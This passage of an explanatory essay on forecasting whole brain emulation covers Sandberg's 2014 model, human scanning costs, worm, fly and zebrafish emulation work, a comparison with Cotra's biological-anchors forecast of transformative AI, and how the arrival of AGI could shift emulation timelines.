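Scanning a human brain is much further away. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts a mouse brain at 10,000 times the volume of a fly's and a human brain at 30 million times, so a human brain is about 3,000 times larger than a mouse's. Scaled up by that factor, the Wellcome Trust's imaging plan would need 300,000 microscope-years, or 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade. Light microscopy should reduce this considerably, but the estimate shows how much scanning technology would have to improve to meet the model's ten-year mean.

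#### The missing scanning budget

Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, even with proofreading basically automated, and that later ones would cost tens of billions. He reaches this estimate by multiplying the cost of a mouse connectome by about a thousand. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent.

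The 2014 model leaves out the cost of scanning, so a project with $5 million for computers gets its scan as easily as one with $1 billion. Sandberg acknowledged the gap and suggested adding a budget constraint. The constraint would matter a great deal at today's estimates, which put the cost of a first scan at a hundred times the largest computing budget in the model. Scanning would then be the limiting technology far more than 8% of the time.

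### Has the industrial start happened?

If industrial research is equally likely to start in any year of the model's 30-year window, it had about a 40% chance of starting before the end of 2026. Whether it has started depends partly on the definition. The male fly map and the American mouse programme are large, organised efforts that go well beyond the small samples of 2014, and one could reasonably say that industrial research has begun for the mouse.

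Research on emulating the human brain has not reached industrial scale. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons considers even the research on insects and young fish piecemeal, and argues that about $100 million could turn it into an industrial pipeline.

If the start has not happened by the end of 2026 but still comes by 2044, the model's average start date moves from 2029 to about 2035. The average scanning date moves from about 2041 to 2047, and the neuroscience date also moves back by six or seven years. The median arrival date would move less, because hardware determines the date in more than half of the successful Koh and Magee scenarios.

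### What the worm and the fly show about neuroscience

*C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Schons notes that a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, and the worm's wiring has been available since 1986. Of the conditions in Sandberg's model, only the neuroscience is missing. After 40 years, nobody has produced a faithful emulation, and the best worm models reproduce only specific behaviours.

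A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds or how it changes over time. To measure this, researchers have to record living neurons. Even in the worm, they have recorded only about half of the neurons at once, for a few minutes, in animals held still. In freely moving worms they record less than a third. Schons blames the worm's rapid bending, which no current tracking software can follow, and argues that larger animals are easier in some respects. For that reason, and because worm research was never industrial in scale, the worm's record is a reason to worry about the neuroscience delay but a poor basis for estimating its length.

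Progress was faster on the fly brain. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley used the female fly's wiring to build a model of about 140,000 simple neurons. When the researchers stimulated its taste neurons with simulated sugar, activity spread through the network in a pattern that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced an act of feeding and grooming. But most of the virtual brain was inactive, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

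A simulation can also behave realistically without reproducing how the animal's brain works. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked much like a real one. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot explain the walking, and the authors call the model biologically meaningless. Anyone judging whether neuroscience is good enough for emulation would have to test the simulated brain's internal activity and its response to disturbances, as well as its behaviour.

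Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it behaved, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Modellers can use the two datasets to check whether the brain's wiring predicts its activity. Schons expects a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, given enough funding.

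The same approach won't work for a human. Optical methods can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements a second. Recording every human neuron 200 times a second would take about 17 trillion, nearly a million times as many, and the neurons lie too deep for the microscopes to reach. Scientists would have to infer most of the brain's activity from its structure and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do. The model has no separate date for this step, so its neuroscience delay has to include it.

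Sandberg says he has no data for estimating that delay. A forecaster would normally look at how long similar projects took, but for interpreting scans, he writes, "the reference class will become apparent too late to be useful." The 30-year spread therefore expresses his uncertainty rather than a record of past projects. If the distribution is normal, only about one draw in 700 exceeds the mean by more than 90 years, which is a confident assumption for a problem of unknown type. A distribution with a longer tail would leave the earliest dates almost unchanged and move many of the later ones into the next century.

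The model also leaves out how scanning and neuroscience could help each other. Sandberg suggested adding this feedback, and work on the fly supports the idea, since the Berkeley group published its fly model in the same year as the map it used. But the worm still hasn't been emulated four decades after it was completely mapped, which is evidence against such feedback.

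## Comparison with biological anchors and later emulation forecasts

Sandberg's method of finding the year in which affordable computing meets an uncertain requirement also works for technologies other than emulation. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, made the same kind of calculation for *transformative AI* (TAI), meaning AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Several years of data on the report's inputs now exist, so it can be used to test this type of forecast, which has not yet been done with Sandberg's model.

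### From biology to a date

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology used as a first guess at the computation needed to train such an AI. Cotra's main anchor is the processing speed of the human brain, which she puts at about 10¹⁵ FLOPS. She multiplies this by ten because artificial networks are more crudely designed, which gives 10¹⁶ FLOPS. A network running at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the values adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

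The training requirement is a total number of operations (FLOP), not a speed (FLOPS). Cotra estimates it as

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. The network needs KPᵅ training signals. In Cotra's default case, α is about 0.8, so a network ten times larger needs about six times as many signals. H, the *effective horizon length*, is the amount of experience needed to produce one signal.

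A network that predicts the next word finds out almost at once whether it was right, but one that must learn a new skill over several months may get a single signal for the whole period. Lengthening H from a second to a year multiplies the computation by about 30 million. The medians therefore run from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. Cotra treats short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses, adds three other anchors, and weights them all by judgement:

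| Anchor | Source of the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32 (10²⁴ FLOP), times about 1,000 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The formula, with a signal every few seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Long horizons, but only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The formula, with a signal every few hours or days | 30% |
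| Neural network, long horizon | The formula, with a signal every few months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons (10⁴¹ FLOP) | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

Some of these figures are very rough. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. She also ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, roughly the amount used for the game-playing program AlphaStar in 2019, and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP. She argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative system already.

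The model turns the requirement into dates by projecting three trends. Better algorithms reduce the requirement every year, while cheaper hardware and growing budgets increase how much computation a project can buy. The probability for a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that a project could afford by then. If the requirement is higher than the evolution anchor, the model assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog review from 2022, reports probabilities of 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In August 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040 in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*.

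### How the inputs fared

Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected training efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. At the actual rate, a trillionfold increase takes 12 years instead of about 22.

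Cotra had based the estimate mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a system that nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

The model's structure held up better than its predicted date. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an updated version that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. That date is still a forecast, but most of the change came from correcting inputs rather than rebuilding the model.

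### Training a new system or running a copied brain

Sandberg's model uses the computing speed needed to run one emulated brain, whereas Cotra's uses the total computation needed to train a new system. An emulation does not need this training because the scanned brain already contains the results of evolution and a lifetime of learning. The 10³¹ FLOP in Cotra's short-horizon case would run a level 5 emulation for about 32 years.

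An emulation project does not need to train its system, but it must scan a brain and interpret the scan, so Sandberg adds a delay for each step. Cotra's model has no equivalent delays and, according to Epoch AI's guide to her report, treats computing power as a key bottleneck to progress in AI. Unlike Cotra, Sandberg keeps budgets within a fixed range and assumes that the computation needed at each emulation level never falls, although a more efficient synapse model has since cut one estimate for electrophysiology by a factor of about 700.

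The two models also differ in where they allow for uncertainty. Sandberg's program fits a new price curve in every scenario but gives each level of emulation an exact computing demand. Cotra spreads the computing requirement from 10²³ FLOP to beyond 10⁴¹ but uses single best guesses for the pace of progress in hardware and algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this made the model overconfident. Astral Codex Ten agrees that using distributions for these inputs might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those typically expected in 2026.

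#### Equalling a brain and emulating one

Doing what a brain can do may take far less computing power than emulating it. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated that about 10¹⁵ FLOPS would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. The detailed five-compartment model from the 2025 report on brain emulation needs about 14,000 times as much, and the roadmap's level 5 needs ten million times as much.

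Most of this difference comes from the synapses. Cotra cites Carlsmith's figures of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a brain has 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 10¹⁵ FLOPS allows about six operations per synapse per second. The five-compartment model uses 80,000, most of them while no signal is arriving.

Unlike an emulation, an AI can leave out anything that doesn't improve its results. Carlsmith's figure is uncertain too, but the difference is so large that hardware could be good enough for human-level AI long before it is good enough for a detailed emulation.

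AI forecasters have given the emulation route little weight. In combining models that forecast transformative AI, Epoch AI gives Cotra's half the weight and one labelled "Whole Brain Emulation" 3%. The emulation model has a median of 2064, the same as Sandberg's, and an 88% chance by 2100. If it is Sandberg's model, Epoch AI's figures must exclude the scenarios that fail, since only 80% of his scenarios ever succeed.

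### Do such models only return their authors' guesses?

Sandberg raises this objection himself, writing that the model is in many ways "merely a convolution of given prior distributions" and that those distributions are his own guesses. A convolution is the distribution of the sum of independent uncertain quantities, such as a start date and a delay. He defends the model on the grounds that it lets readers see what follows from different assumptions and that anyone can update it as evidence arrives.

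Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum LessWrong, went further in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*, which rejected the whole practice of dating AI from biology. As Astral Codex Ten recounts the essay, Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI systems need not use computation in the same way, so the brain's processing speed says little about what an AI needs. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. In the review's paraphrase, someone will still be publishing a biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away when it is only two years off. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.)

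Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy at the time, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targets assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that the report does not make. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on AI timelines.

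Cotra's evolution anchor is the clearest example of such a limit. She gives a 90% chance that training transformative AI with 2020 methods would take no more computation than evolution used. This doesn't require the AI to work like a brain. A better method would lower the true requirement, so discovering one would not refute the upper bound.

Events have supported parts of both positions. Astral Codex Ten finds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had arrived by 2026, and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come before the 2050s because researchers would look for a faster approach if the current one was slow, and that prediction now looks more accurate than Cotra's original median.

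Yudkowsky's point about different uses of computation mostly does not apply to Sandberg's model, since an emulation has to work like a brain. The charge that the model returns its author's guesses is more serious. Cotra's worst input was a growth rate that others could measure within a few years, and because she had stated it openly, they could correct it. The corresponding weak point in Sandberg's model is the neuroscience delay. Researchers cannot yet correct that estimate in the same way, because nobody will know the length of the delay until someone has emulated at least a small brain.

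### Later forecasts of human emulation

Three later sources offer forecasts to compare with Sandberg's, though not all give a date. At a workshop near Oxford in May 2023, Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving human bodies or brains for possible revival. Schons added a budget and a timeline to his essay on brain emulation.

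| Forecast | Method | What counts as success | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Random draws from the author's distributions | A working emulation of a human brain | Median of 2064, if ever |
| McIntyre, in the Foresight Institute report, 2023 | One person's judgement | An uploaded human brain | Possibly by 2028 |
| McKenzie and colleagues, 2025 | Survey of 22 practitioners | Revival of people preserved by 2025 | No date; average 62% chance that it ever becomes possible |
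| Schons, 2026 | Technology trends and talks with over 50 researchers | A generic human brain emulation | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later |

McIntyre thought that scanning every synapse in a human brain could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Schons's cost estimate for a first human connectome is about a thousand times higher. McIntyre's timeline ends in 2028, less than two years from now, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet, so that date looks unachievable.

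Schons forecasts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, before the middle half of Sandberg's arrival dates, which starts in 2053. He calls this timeline optimistic and says it depends on first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons. A convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion. He expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, which is less than he estimates the connectome alone would cost at current equipment prices, so the forecast seems to depend on scanning becoming cheaper.

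Schons also has a less demanding goal. He expects the first emulations to be generic, without the memories and personality of any individual, because researchers would almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. The 2008 roadmap's definition requires a model of a particular brain, so these would not count as whole brain emulations. Someone who accepts Schons's dates should expect emulation in Sandberg's sense to arrive later still.

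The biostasis survey has the opposite problem, because its standard is stricter than Sandberg's. To revive someone preserved by 2025, an emulation must be of that particular person, and the preserved brain must still contain the necessary information. Respondents gave revival by emulation an average chance of 62%, compared with 53% for repair by molecular nanotechnology and 23% for more conventional repair of cells. Asked which method would become available first, 64% chose emulation. They disagreed about whether emulation would really bring the person back, with 73% at least leaning towards yes and 23% towards no.

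McKenzie and colleagues received replies from only 22 of the 46 people they invited, and they warn that people who work in biostasis are probably more optimistic than other scientists. Even so, the respondents saw a substantial chance that emulation would never revive anyone preserved so far. Part of that doubt may concern damage from current preservation methods, which is irrelevant to Sandberg's forecast.

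Sandberg returned to the subject at the 2023 workshop, which he chaired with Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute. In his talk, he asked whether emulation and AI were a "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" The published summary describes him as optimistic about collaboration between disciplines but cautious about the remaining difficulties, and it gives no new date for emulation. The thirty participants met partly because forecast dates for AGI had moved closer, and some hoped that emulation could arrive in time to make advanced AI safer.

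### If AGI arrives first

The 2014 model has no term for AI that speeds up neuroscience. This omission was minor when both technologies seemed distant, but most forecasts now put AGI well before emulation. According to Astral Codex Ten, opinions in 2026 about when AGI will arrive range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Sandberg's model gives emulation only about a 2% chance of arriving before 2040.

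AGI could do much of the remaining work, including tracing neurons, correcting the maps, designing experiments and fitting models to recordings. But a person or robot would still have to handle the tissue. Cultured neurons need months to mature before researchers can use them to learn how synapses change, and preparing a brain for imaging takes several weeks. Because scanning destroys the brain, a careful project would first test the whole process on at least one mouse.

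Many of these steps have to happen in order. With perhaps $10 billion of equipment and no failures, the sequence might take six months after AGI arrives. A year or more is a more realistic minimum, and each failed test would add to it. Checking long-term behaviour is especially slow. A mouse emulation that acts normally for a minute could still go wrong after a month, and finding out takes a month unless the emulation runs faster than real time.

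Schons is more doubtful about the gains from AI, which he expects to speed up some parts of the work greatly but not to multiply progress across dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit the speed of much of the laboratory work, and the field relies on skills that take years at the bench to learn. The timeline depends heavily on how many rounds of experiments are necessary. Emulation could follow AGI within a couple of years if a few rounds are enough, but it could still take decades if each round reveals another kind of molecule that the model has to include.

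Adding an AI term to Sandberg's model could bring the emulation date forward. In the scenario with a $100 million budget, hardware is ready in 2044 and neuroscience in 2061, so emulation arrives in 2061. If AGI arrived in 2035 and completed both the scanning and the neuroscience within two years, hardware would become the limiting technology and emulation would arrive in 2044, 17 years earlier. If the five-compartment model is also detailed enough, $100 million would buy the necessary processing power well before 2037, and emulation would arrive in 2037. If AGI arrived in 2047 instead, emulation would arrive in 2049 whether or not the five-compartment model is detailed enough.

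AGI could also weaken the reason to build an emulation. If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, an AI could do a person's work with a small fraction of the computing power that a detailed emulation needs, so few buyers would want emulations for labour. The money would have to come from medicine, brain research or people who want to preserve a particular person. Sandberg's model assumes that some project always has at least a million dollars to spend on computers, so it cannot represent a future in which emulation is possible but nobody pays for it.
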